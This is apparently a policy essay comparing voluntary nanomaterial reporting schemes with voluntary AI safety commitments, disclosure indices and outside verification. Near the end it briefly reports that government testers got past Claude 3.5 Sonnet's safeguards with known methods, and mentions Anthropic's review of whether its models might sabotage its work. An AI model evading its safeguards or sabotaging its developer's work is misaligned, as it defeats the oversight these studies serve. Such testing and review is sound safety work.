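Only four companies joined the In-Depth Program, fewer than the five to 25 participants that EPA thought might be involved at any one time. EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their nanomaterials voluntarily. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology policy making* (2013), which summarises a survey by the business scholar Claire Auplat, compares this kind of result with an expected 15 participants. The 15 in EPA's paperwork were substances, and several companies could have sponsored one substance together, so four out of 15 is not a participation rate.

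The UK reporting scheme started slowly and then stalled. Six months after it opened, it had received four submissions from industry and two from universities (Bergeson 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Defra believed that companies were preparing more, but none arrived in the autumn. By the end of the year, officials were rewriting the guidance and planning a letter to remind companies why the scheme mattered (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total was still nine in May 2008. Defra then paid for a telephone survey of companies and researchers and offered advice or site visits to anyone willing to submit data (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The scheme had 11 submissions by late 2008 and a final total of 13, including 11 from industry.

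Britain's nanomaterials industry was small, so thirteen submissions was not necessarily a poor response. Defra's *A scoping study into the manufacture and use of nanomaterials* (2010), based on research from 2005, found only "a handful" of identifiable manufacturers. Its table of significant companies, some of which used nanomaterials without making them, has 15 entries. If each of the 11 industry submissions came from a different company, the participation rate would be 73%. Researchers at Cardiff University later found 78 companies with an interest in nanotechnology and a base or substantial operations in Britain, which would make the rate 14%. Neither rate is reliable, because the Cardiff list includes companies with nothing to report and the earlier table omitted companies that did not advertise what they made.

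### Why companies stayed out

The cost of taking part partly explains who joined. EPA estimated that a Basic response would take 154 hours of staff time, costing $8,279, and that an In-Depth response would cost $130,584 in staff time, both excluding laboratory tests. BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric could easily afford the smaller sum, and all four joined the Basic Program. The work was a greater burden for a start-up with a dozen employees, and two commenters had warned EPA about the burden on small firms.

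But cost does not explain everything, since none of those four large companies joined the In-Depth Program. The four companies that did all worked with carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles, and they may have had less to lose by volunteering. GAO reports that EPA was already using its powers over new chemicals to require tests from one nanotube manufacturer. Other nanotube companies could therefore reasonably expect to have to do some testing anyway.

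Companies also worried about disclosing information. When Defra asked British companies what was holding them back, they mentioned confidentiality, a lack of resources and uncertainty about what the scheme covered. The 2005 scoping study had met the same reluctance, and its researchers thought companies might fear giving away business strategy or intellectual property, or prompting regulators to interfere with their research. EPA offered to protect confidential information, and two participants used this to keep even their names off the public list, but such protection does not help a company that fears the regulator itself.

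This fear had some basis. EPA said one of the programme's successes was that the information had helped it identify and follow up with several companies that should have filed notices for their carbon nanotubes and similar materials. EPA was right to do this, since the law applied to those companies whether they volunteered or not. But a company unsure whether it had complied had a good reason to stay out, or at least to consult a lawyer first.

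Publicity was another deterrent. An investment analyst told Schmidt that some companies had begun to assure shareholders that they did not use nanomaterials. The head of a trade group complained that alarm about the risks discouraged companies from using nanotechnology openly. Such companies would gain little from EPA's offer to thank them by name on a website. *The challenges of adopting voluntary health, safety and environment measures*, which examines earlier American programmes, lists incentives to participate among the key elements of a voluntary scheme, along with official guidance, technical help and transparency. The Stewardship Program offered some guidance but very little incentive to participate.

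The best survey evidence comes from Groves, Frater and colleagues at Cardiff (2009), in *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries*. They searched for what the 78 companies had published about their social and environmental responsibilities, and interviewed 15 companies. They found that 86% of the smallest companies and 73% of other small and medium-sized ones had published nothing on the subject online. Interviewees blamed cost and a lack of expertise, and some raised intellectual property. One said that for a small company "a long timeframe is six months". Most also expected regulation to stay much as it was, so they had little reason to volunteer to avoid stricter rules.

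The study covered corporate responsibility in general, not companies' reasons for ignoring Defra's scheme, so it can only suggest an explanation. But most of the companies interviewed said they took precautions to protect their workers. Several of the small ones did so because their directors had brought careful habits from universities or larger firms. A company that stayed out of a voluntary scheme may therefore have been handling its materials well and seen no point in telling anyone.

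Surveys of this industry also have a participation problem. *Results of the 2019 Survey of Engineered Nanomaterial Occupational Health and Safety* reports replies from 45 of 573 eligible companies, or less than 8%. The companies that answered were probably those that took safety most seriously. We would most like to hear from the companies that avoid both regulators and researchers, but we know the least about their reasons for not taking part.

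### Who has signed the AI commitments

The AI commitments seem to have done far better. The White House commitments reached 16 signatories, including Nvidia and IBM, which joined in September 2023. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. But the White House had approached the companies itself, so a participation rate based on its invitations would have the same defect as EPA's figure of 150.

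The Seoul commitments drew a wider group. The first 16 signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, and xAI. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to 20. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the most important Chinese developers, did not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign a separate set of commitments from a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, along with 15 other Chinese companies, so they were not opposed to voluntary commitments in general.

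The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, but not all of them did. In March 2025, METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks, including ten of the original 16. IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories were missing from METR's list. The list included xAI, which had published a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

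California's transparency law took effect in January 2026, so a count of published frameworks in late 2026 could include companies that were obeying the law rather than volunteering. The figure from early 2025 is therefore a better test of what companies did when they were bound only by their own promises.

The newer Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has attracted fewer companies. Ten companies and six countries signed it in November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories, but not Google or Meta. Neither the United States nor China signed. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta had both signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so a company that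 joins one voluntary scheme will not necessarily join the next.

### Whether it is enough that few companies matter

Nearly all developers of the very strongest AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at Seoul and published a framework. EPA had to find hundreds of obscure firms, whereas only a handful of well-known companies can build the most capable AI models. Some people may conclude that AI has solved the problem of participation.

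This argument has considerable merit. A voluntary scheme for frontier AI does not need thousands of participants, and the companies that reach a dangerous capability first will probably be among those that have promised to look for it. Their tests could also give governments and other developers some warning. But the argument is based on participation among the few current leaders, and as we have seen, how complete participation looks depends heavily on which companies are counted.

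The group of companies developing frontier AI changes over time. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek when companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but by January 2025 its models were competing with those of much larger American companies. A list of signatories can become less complete even if no one leaves it, so someone has to keep inviting new developers.

Absentees also matter more when a scheme aims to prevent misuse than when it aims to collect information. If 19 out of 20 developers join a scheme for collecting information, the regulator learns about most of the industry and misses only what the other developer would have reported. But if the aim is to stop anyone from using AI to make a biological weapon, one capable model without safeguards may be enough to defeat the scheme, because a malicious user can choose that model over the safeguarded ones.

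Limited participation is a particular concern with open-weight models, whose developers release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to download. Users can alter the model and its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese developers, several of which have not joined the Seoul commitments. These models are some months behind the best closed ones, which gives the rest of the world time to prepare but does not remove the danger. Even a developer that signs can control only what it does before release. After that, safety also depends on the model's users, who far outnumber the signatories.

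Signing the Seoul commitments also required less of a company than joining EPA's Basic Program. A company could sign without handing over any data, and most of the work came afterwards. A Basic Program participant had to collect information on its materials and send it to a regulator that might use it to write rules. If EPA had asked companies only to endorse the responsible development of nanomaterials, more than 31 would surely have done so. Publishing a safety framework is a fairer equivalent to an EPA submission, and by that measure the rate falls from 100% of signatories to 60%.

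Even METR's total counts a company with a very thin framework as a full participant, much as a company that left most of EPA's form blank counted as one of the 29. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. None got more than 35% of the available marks, and the lowest got 8%. The criteria are debatable, because those industries are older and have much longer experience of their own risks.

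The nearest AI equivalent to the In-Depth Program would be giving outside testers access to an unreleased model so they can investigate what it can do. The executive order of June 2026 invites companies to do this with the US government. The companies' response will be better evidence of their willingness to take part than the number of signatures on any of the declarations.

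## What companies disclose

A company can join a voluntary programme and still reveal very little. If the public cannot find out whether a nanomaterial is toxic, or what an AI developer found when it tested its latest model, the company may never have produced the information, may have kept it to itself, or may have given it to a regulator on condition that the regulator not publish it.

The public lacks the test result in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If nobody has run the test, disclosure cannot provide the result. If a company has kept the result to itself, someone must persuade or compel the company to share it. If a regulator already has the result, the remedy depends on how much of it the regulator may make public.

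### Gaps in the Stewardship Program

EPA ran into all of these problems, and learned much more about what companies were making than about whether it was safe. EPA reported in January 2009 that most submissions to its programme described a material's physical and chemical properties, its uses and the company's precautions. Very few included a study of the material's toxicity or environmental fate (where it goes after it escapes, and whether it breaks down). A number lacked hazard or exposure data.

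EPA could not tell why a study was missing. Under the Basic Program, it asked only for information that companies already had, so a company that had never tested its material could submit a complete answer without any toxicity data. If a company had tested its material but left out the results, its submission would have looked the same. EPA was also unsure whether each participant had reported all of its nanomaterials, and it found that details of manufacture, processing or use were missing in a number of cases.

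The In-Depth Program, which was meant to produce new data, gave clearer evidence of whether companies would volunteer to test. Few took part, and EPA reasonably inferred that most would not volunteer, though some may have preferred to test in private or through another programme.

EPA also received information that was not made public. Nine of the 29 participants kept the name of at least one chemical off the public list by claiming it as confidential business information. As a result, 16 entries on the list have no chemical name, including all three of Dow's. EPA knew what these materials were, but an outside toxicologist could not have connected them with any published research. The claims also limited what EPA could report about individual submissions.

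EPA published a good deal of material. In late 2008, its *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* had files from 11 companies and trade associations. A company could keep part of a submission confidential and supply an edited copy for the public. BASF, for example, had seven files on the site, one for each material it had reported, but three of them are unnamed on the public list.

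The files ranged from 13 pages on a General Electric material to 618 pages from an association of silica manufacturers. The second longest, at 414 pages, came from the carbon black industry. Companies had been making both substances for decades before anyone thought of them as nanomaterials, so studies had plenty of time to accumulate. Although a long file is not necessarily useful, EPA probably received the most information about the oldest materials.

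### Two verdicts on the same data

The Environmental Defense Fund, DuPont's partner in the Nano Risk Framework, judged EPA's voluntary reporting programme a failure. In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), it pointed out that participants had supplied data on toxicity or environmental fate for at most a few per cent of the nanomaterials, and that much of what they supplied was secret. It had also predicted that EPA would be unable to tell whether companies had reported everything, because the programme had no measure of completeness.

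EPA called the programme successful, arguing mainly that companies had given it valuable data, especially on the properties and uses of their materials, that it could not otherwise have obtained in less than a year. It said it had also learned what precautions companies took, which materials were still in the laboratory, and how to organise a reporting form, which would be useful if it later made reporting compulsory. Participants had reported 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that the OECD had selected for international testing, so EPA thought the programme had covered materials of global importance.

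Environmental Defense Fund and EPA judged the programme by different standards, though they largely agreed on the facts, since EPA listed most of the shortcomings itself. Environmental Defense Fund wanted EPA and the public to be able to judge the safety of nanomaterials, and they still could not. EPA only asked whether it understood the industry better than before. It did, but almost any programme would have met that standard, because even a handful of submissions would have taught EPA something.

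The advisory committee that helped design the programme proposed a more demanding test, which covered both the amount and the quality of the information. EPA's interim report dealt mainly with the amount. EPA left its analysis of how useful and complete the submissions were to the final report. It reported finding no submission that called for action against an unreasonable risk, but this would be more reassuring if more submissions had included toxicity studies.

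### Why a company may prefer not to know

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that companies have reason not to look for evidence of harm. She writes that environmental law generally does not require them to assess the harm they might cause, and burdens them with more regulation if they do, which reinforces their natural inclination to stay silent. Her summary, which appears in Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, adds that when the stakes are high, companies will also spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

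A simple calculation shows how the incentive works. Suppose that a test costs c and that the company thinks it has a probability p of revealing a hazard. A bad result would cost the company L in restrictions, lawsuits and lost sales, while a good result would be worth B, perhaps because it reassures customers. Testing pays only if

(1 − p) × B > c + p × L

Suppose a company can test its material for $100,000. There is a 90% chance of a good result, which would bring in $200,000, and a 10% chance of a bad one, which would cost $5 million. The expected gain is $180,000 and the expected cost, including the test, is $600,000, so the company does better not to test, even though it thinks its material is probably harmless. The calculation leaves out the benefit to workers and neighbours of knowing the result, because the company does not receive that benefit.

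American chemicals law had some of these features. TSCA states that manufacturers are responsible for developing data on the effects of their chemicals, but EPA generally had to write a rule before it could demand a particular test of a chemical already on the market. The law requires companies to report any evidence of a substantial risk that they obtain, so a company that never runs a test has no result to report. Evidence of harm could also lead to costly requirements. When EPA reviewed nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals, it limited the uses of some and required gloves, respirators or further tests.

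Malloy draws on Wagner to explain why the American and British reporting schemes produced so little. The argument is persuasive, but the results of the two schemes do not prove it. A start-up with no toxicologist and no money would have sent EPA as little data as a company that was afraid of what tests would show. The large firms that stayed out of the In-Depth Program are better evidence for Wagner's argument, since they could afford to take part. But an industry body and the British government jointly led the OECD's tests of zinc oxide and cerium oxide, so at least some companies were willing to have their materials tested if they did it collectively.

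Ignorance also protects a company less than the calculation suggests if someone else is likely to discover the hazard. A company that will be sued anyway may save money by finding the problem early, while it can still change the product. Wagner's argument is therefore most convincing for harms that take years to appear and are hard to trace to one manufacturer, like the ones people feared from nanoparticles.

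AI developers, however, have to measure what their models can do in order to sell them, and some of those measurements also serve as safety evidence. For example, a test of programming skill gives some idea of how well a model could attack computer systems. But a developer gains much less commercially from testing whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen. If it would, the developer's own safety framework may require it to add safeguards or delay the release.

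### What the White House signatories made public

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most thorough study of disclosure under a voluntary AI scheme. It covers all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments and breaks the eight promises down into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model.

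Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. The researchers used only information the companies had deliberately published, and they stopped collecting it on 31 December 2024.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The average score was between 52% and 54%, depending on the version of the paper. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

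Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme against insider threats.

The scores reflect what the researchers could find in public, so they don't show that companies kept about half of their promises. A company received a zero whenever there was no adequate public evidence, even if it had done the work without disclosing it. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could in principle have kept the other seven, disclosed nothing, and scored zero on all of them.

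The scores can also be too generous. Companies that made no audio or visual models still received full marks for watermarking, a way of labelling AI-generated content, because the promise did not apply to them. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study is therefore a good measure of what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, but a much weaker measure of how they behaved.

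A year after companies first signed the White House commitments, Grant Fergusson of the campaign group EPIC complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even where companies claimed to have tested their models comprehensively for dangerous behaviour, outsiders knew neither the results nor exactly what the testers had looked for. Such a company has produced safety information, unlike a nanomaterials manufacturer that never ran a test, but it has withheld most of it, so the practical difference for the public is small.

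Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after making their commitments, explaining what they did about each one and whether they would have done it anyway. This would take little effort for companies that had kept their word. A company that published nothing would have missed a deadline, so readers could infer more from its silence.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

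The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader than the White House commitments. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score AI developers on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to the effects of their models in use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, assessed 13 companies. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies, which use similar methods, so they are not independent.

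The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but part of the drop came from the researchers making the index harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

There are better signs that companies had become less open. The researchers ask companies to report on their own practices, and the share that agreed fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The drop also affected the scores, since a company can use its own report to publish information for the first time. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the top scorers, gave figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its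 model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time of release. Only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results attract customers, whereas risk results could help people who want to sue. This is close to Wagner's account of the chemicals industry, although the figures don't show whether the other nine companies withheld risk results or ran no tests.

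Google was not among the four, and one of its releases illustrates the problem. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short document that includes safety results, until mid-April. Google said that it had already tested the model for safety and that the release was experimental. If so, the information existed and the public waited about three weeks for it. The label "experimental" may fairly warn customers that a product is unfinished, but it does not stop anyone from misusing it.

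A late report is much better than none, because researchers can still find mistakes in it and customers can still change their minds. But publishing before release also lets outsiders object when it is easier for the company to act on their objections. If a report comes out three weeks after the launch, acting on an objection would mean withdrawing a product that people are already using.

### When secrecy protects the public

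More disclosure is not always better when it concerns security, because a detailed description of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. In the study of the White House commitments, a company with no protection against insiders would have scored zero on that indicator, and so would a company that had excellent protection but had described it only to the government.

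Some of the zeros may be less serious than they look. Several signatories, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are better known for using models than for building them, and Wang and colleagues concede that the commitment seems inappropriate for companies that mostly do not develop models. Meta publishes the weights of its main models, so it needs to protect those weights from theft only until it releases them.

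By the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies had disclosed measures against theft of their model weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the index itself, which had led some companies to make new disclosures. They argue that companies can disclose as much as the index requires with little or no loss of security. As evidence, they note that Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough to earn this point, even though both cite security as a reason for not disclosing some other things.

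This shows that companies often don't need to stay silent about security, though their disclosures may not be worth much. A company can safely announce that it restricts access to its weights and watches for insider threats, but we cannot judge from this whether a skilled attacker could get in. For that, we would need to know what happened when experts tried to break in and which weaknesses they found, which an attacker would also want to know.

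We can still separate facts that mainly help an attacker from facts that mainly help people judge the company. The first group includes the exact layout of a network, any unrepaired flaws, and the particular questions to which a model gave useful answers about making a pathogen, and it is prudent to keep these secret. The second group includes whether the company tested its defences at all, whether outsiders took part, how capable an attacker it was preparing for, and whether it fixed the serious problems before release. An attacker would learn little from the second group, so a company that withholds it leaves a real gap in its disclosure.

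Commercial secrecy needs a different justification. Dow kept the names of three nanomaterials confidential, presumably to protect itself from competitors, and publishing them would have been a greater risk to its profits than to anyone's health. Society has some interest in protecting trade secrets, because companies might otherwise invest less in new materials. But workers and consumers have a strong interest in knowing what they are exposed to, and secrecy does not make them safer.

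AI companies have security and commercial reasons to withhold information, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which applies. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may hide how much computing power they use because they regard it as a competitive advantage. Neither reason has much to do with safety. The Seoul commitments allow signatories to withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but each company decides for itself when an exception applies. It would help if companies said which exception they were using.

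### Reporting in confidence

One compromise is for companies to give sensitive information to a public body that keeps it secret. The Stewardship Program shows that this can be useful. EPA reviewed every submission, including those with confidential parts, much as it reviewed new chemicals. It could also combine the submissions to publish industry-wide figures, such as how many materials were still only for research, without exposing any one company.

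Such figures would be harder to publish for frontier AI. EPA had enough participants to hide each one in the total, but frontier AI has only a few leading developers. If a government reported that one of five developers had failed a security test, journalists and rivals would soon try to identify it, and the other four would have good reason to help them.

In Wang and colleagues' study, only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate AI, direct access to their models to assess the risks. The researchers did not count ordinary contacts, such as testimony to Congress or sales of AI systems to agencies, because they were looking for exchanges of non-public information.

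Confidential reporting is probably the best way to handle an unrepaired security flaw, since the government can warn other developers without warning attackers. It works less well as a general substitute for publication. Independent scientists cannot correct mistakes in a study they have never seen, and customers cannot use a secret report to choose a safer product. The public also has to trust that officials have understood the information and will act on it. That is hard to do if the officials' own procedures are secret, as they were when the White House withheld its framework for testing AI models in 2026.

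Governments could reduce this difficulty by publishing their questions, the names of the companies that answered, and a short conclusion about each model, while withholding the dangerous details. EPA's edited submissions worked in much this way. But even in confidence, companies cannot share results from tests that nobody has run, and they may still not be candid.

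## Who checks what companies say

A regulator who receives a confidential report still has to decide whether to believe it. Verification means that someone other than the company checks whether its reports are true and whether it does what it promised. This differs from disclosure, since a company can publish a long safety report that nobody has checked, or let an inspector confirm its claims and publish nothing. It also differs from internal review. An AI developer's staff who try to make a model misbehave, or a board committee that reviews the results, may find serious problems, but they work for the company whose claims are in question.

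### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its nanotubes passed a toxicity test and that its workers always wear respirators. Outsiders could have four kinds of evidence for these claims.

- Self-report: they have the company's word.
- Document review: an outsider reads the test report and the safety manual, looking for gaps and contradictions.
- Outside testing: an independent laboratory obtains a sample and runs a toxicity test itself.
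- Inspection: someone visits the factory, reads unpublished records, talks to the workers and sees what they are wearing.

A self-report involves no verification. The other three need progressively more access, but an inspection doesn't make a laboratory test redundant. An inspector can see whether workers wear respirators, which testing a sample wouldn't show, but can't tell from watching them whether the nanotubes are toxic.

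Self-reports can mislead without containing an outright lie. *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes by Coglianese and Nash (2016), mentions a US Department of Energy registry where companies recorded cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. According to one study it cites, companies reported so selectively that they could record reductions while their emissions rose. Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient products, relied for years on manufacturers to certify their own products. In 2010 GAO investigators submitted fictitious products and obtained the label for 15 of them, including an alarm clock that supposedly ran on petrol. The agencies in charge then tightened the procedure. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when a government can verify members' claims and spends the money to do so.

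### Eleven nanotechnology programmes

In their 2012 review, Abbott and colleagues covered eleven voluntary arrangements for nanotechnology, including the Stewardship Program, ISO's technical standards and an online safety guide written by experts. They placed each one on a triangle with corners for governments, companies and civil society organisations such as campaign groups. The more a group was involved in creating and running an arrangement, the closer the arrangement sits to that group's corner. The European Commission's code is near the government corner, a consortium of carbon nanomaterial producers is at the company corner, and the Nano Risk Framework lies between companies and civil society.

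They also divided oversight into five tasks: getting an issue onto the agenda, negotiating rules, helping organisations apply them, monitoring compliance, and enforcing the rules. All eleven arrangements helped set the agenda, and several produced rules. Few did much to help companies apply them, and none made significant provision for monitoring.

Companies writing their own rules unsurprisingly left out inspectors, but governments and campaign groups did too. The arrangements occupied six of the triangle's seven zones, and nearly half were collaborations, so we can't blame the omission on any one kind of author.

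Some organisations offered self-assessment instead. The Foresight Institute, a think tank, added scorecards to its guidelines so that companies, professionals and agencies could assess their own work, and a European project produced a similar tool called the CodeMeter. DuPont reported that the Nano Risk Framework had received about 21,000 online visitors and 10,000 downloads by March 2011, but Abbott and colleagues found little public information about how anyone had used it.

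Many of the arrangements also required little, which limits what verification could achieve. In the Responsible NanoCode, for example, each organisation promises to "ensure high standards of occupational health and safety". If one signatory handled its powders inside sealed cabinets and measured the air every week, while another gave its workers masks and measured nothing, both could say that their standards were high. An inspector couldn't contradict either of them, because the code sets no limit on airborne particles and lists no required equipment. The code does come with examples of good practice, but a company that ignores a principle can comply by explaining why.

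The founders hoped the code would become a basis for indicators of compliance, which an inspector might have been able to measure. But the code had very little money and no central organisation to run it. The founders sensibly sought independence from industry and turned down its money, but checking compliance still needs funding, and the public and charitable funding they depended on fell during the recession.

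### The CENARIOS certificate

One of the eleven arrangements, CENARIOS, did involve an outside checker. The Swiss consulting firm Innovation Society and the German inspection company TÜV Süd developed it in 2006 as a certificate for companies that handle nanomaterials. A company had to assess the risks of its products and processes, watch for scientific, legal and social developments that might affect them, and prepare for a crisis. TÜV Süd would then audit the company's system.

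Bühler PARTEC, a Swiss business unit with about 30 employees, was the first company to earn the certificate. It made nanoparticle suspensions for products such as paints and plastics. It received the certificate in September 2007, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Bühler Partec’s nano risk management system certified* (2007). Under the system, the company followed new research and regulations and assessed the risks of each product from the available data. The auditors could therefore confirm that Bühler had an orderly way of noticing risks, but the certificate did not supply toxicity data for particles that nobody had studied.

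The terms were also rather favourable to the company. In Small Times' interview *Näf guides first nanotech risk management certification*, the chairman of the unit's supervisory board said that Bühler had considered several other organisations before choosing its partners. Bühler spent $100,000 on building the system, including internal costs, and expected to spend about $30,000 a year to keep the certificate. One department of TÜV Süd helped to build the system and another certified it. The chairman stressed that the second department was completely independent, but to refuse the certificate it would have had to tell a paying client that its own colleagues had done their job badly. Bühler PARTEC, the first candidate for certification, had also helped to set the standard, which the partners had developed for it.

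TÜV Süd published the standard in September 2008 (Nanowerk, *CENARIOS on track to become global nanotechnology safety standard*, 2008). Abbott and colleagues found no public sign of further development over the next few years and concluded that the programme appeared to have stalled. Price may be part of the reason. Setting up the system cost Bühler about twelve times what EPA expected a company to spend on a Basic submission to the Stewardship Program, and few companies had volunteered for that.

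### A proposed label for tested products

*A New Soft Law Approach to Nanotechnology Oversight* (2010), by Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, two of whom co-wrote that review, proposed a more public kind of certificate. An American government agency would supervise a label, "Tested NT", which a company could put on an individual product after meeting four requirements.

1. It would give the agency data on the product's characteristics, uses and known risks, and all of this would be public. A company could not withhold any of it as confidential business information.
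2. It would run at least one toxicity test from an approved list, usually on animals, using the most likely route of human exposure. A worrying result could lead to further tests.
3. It would agree precautions with the agency, including suitable work practices and monitoring of workers' exposure, and publish them.
4. After the launch, it would collect complaints of harm and sponsor studies of people exposed to the product.

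This is much more demanding than the NanoCode, and it would have produced toxicity data that the Stewardship Program mostly failed to obtain. But the authors decided that, "for practical reasons", companies would test their own products and issue their own certificates. The agency would mainly set the requirements, punish fraud and take the label away from companies that neglected their duties after the launch. Of the four kinds of evidence, the toxicity result would still be a self-report, although the company would have to publish the documents, so outsiders could review them.

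The article's example of TRUSTe shows the risk of self-certification. TRUSTe was a private label meant to show shoppers that a website protected their personal data. Companies, including some of the worst privacy violators, paid a fee, certified their own compliance and displayed the label. Marchant and colleagues cite a survey in which sites with the label were 50% more likely to violate privacy norms than sites without it. They hoped to avoid this problem through publicity and the backing of a government agency, which Americans tended to trust more than industry.

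Abbott and colleagues expected companies with bad test results not to apply for the label. This would help the label's reputation, because few harmful products would carry it. But the public would learn nothing about products without the label, which might be dangerous, untested or just made by a company with trade secrets to protect. In 2012 the scheme was still only a suggestion.

### How much certification helps

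Too few nanotechnology companies have been certified to show whether certification improves safety, so we have to rely on evidence from environmental programmes. Malloy cited a 2008 meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Its results favour outside checks over self-monitoring, but certified companies performed only marginally better than companies in no programme, which suggests that even a programme with outside checks may achieve little.

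*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), a newer and larger meta-analysis of 103 studies covering 23 programmes, is more encouraging. They argue that earlier research was inconclusive partly because most studies looked at a single programme and so could not compare designs. They found that participants' environmental performance depended on how rigorous the programme's internal rules were. Rigour covers more than verification, so we cannot credit the whole effect to inspectors.

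It can also be hard to tell whether certification made factories cleaner or cleaner factories were more likely to apply. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found both effects for ISO 14001, which requires an outside audit. Better performers joined, and they then improved further. Earlier evaluations of programmes without verification had not found this.

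But the gains can be very small. Coglianese and Nash describe another careful study of ISO 14001, in which certified facilities were out of compliance with the law for only one week less, on average, than other facilities. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found only 14 studies of eco-certification with credible methods, six of which found any benefit. Outside checks probably help, but a certificate is modest evidence of good conduct, especially if the auditor examined a company's procedures and not its results.

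### Outside scores for safety frameworks

Outsiders can most easily check AI companies by reading the safety frameworks they publish. The 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible. No company scored above 35%, and one that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies said in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, named a level of capability at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for risks that nobody had thought of.

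The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on their frameworks, published test results and other practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest of the eight companies with a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five were in the D range. Readers may want to discount these grades a little because of the institute's campaigning, but Stelling and colleagues were also unimpressed.

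Researchers can do this work and publish whatever they find without any company's permission, usually with money from donors. But they have no power over a release, and they mostly learn what a company has promised. A company could write an excellent framework, earn a high score for it and then not follow it. Bowman and Hodge's study of five nanotechnology codes and the scoring of the White House signatories had the same limit.

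A reviewer can learn more if the company also shares confidential documents. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its models might sabotage its work, and let the testing organisation METR read material removed from the public version. METR broadly agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. The redacted report and METR's review are both public. Such a review is a better check than scoring a published framework, though Anthropic chose the subject, the reviewer and the evidence.

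### Testing models before release

Outside testing has gone much further in AI than it did under the nanotechnology codes. Britain and the United States set up public institutes to evaluate advanced models, and in autumn 2024 the institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. The American testers used publicly known methods and in most cases got answers that the model should have refused to give.

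The testers published this in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Taxpayers, not Anthropic, paid for their work, but they depended on the company for access. They could warn it about a problem but had no power to delay the launch. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 left this unchanged.

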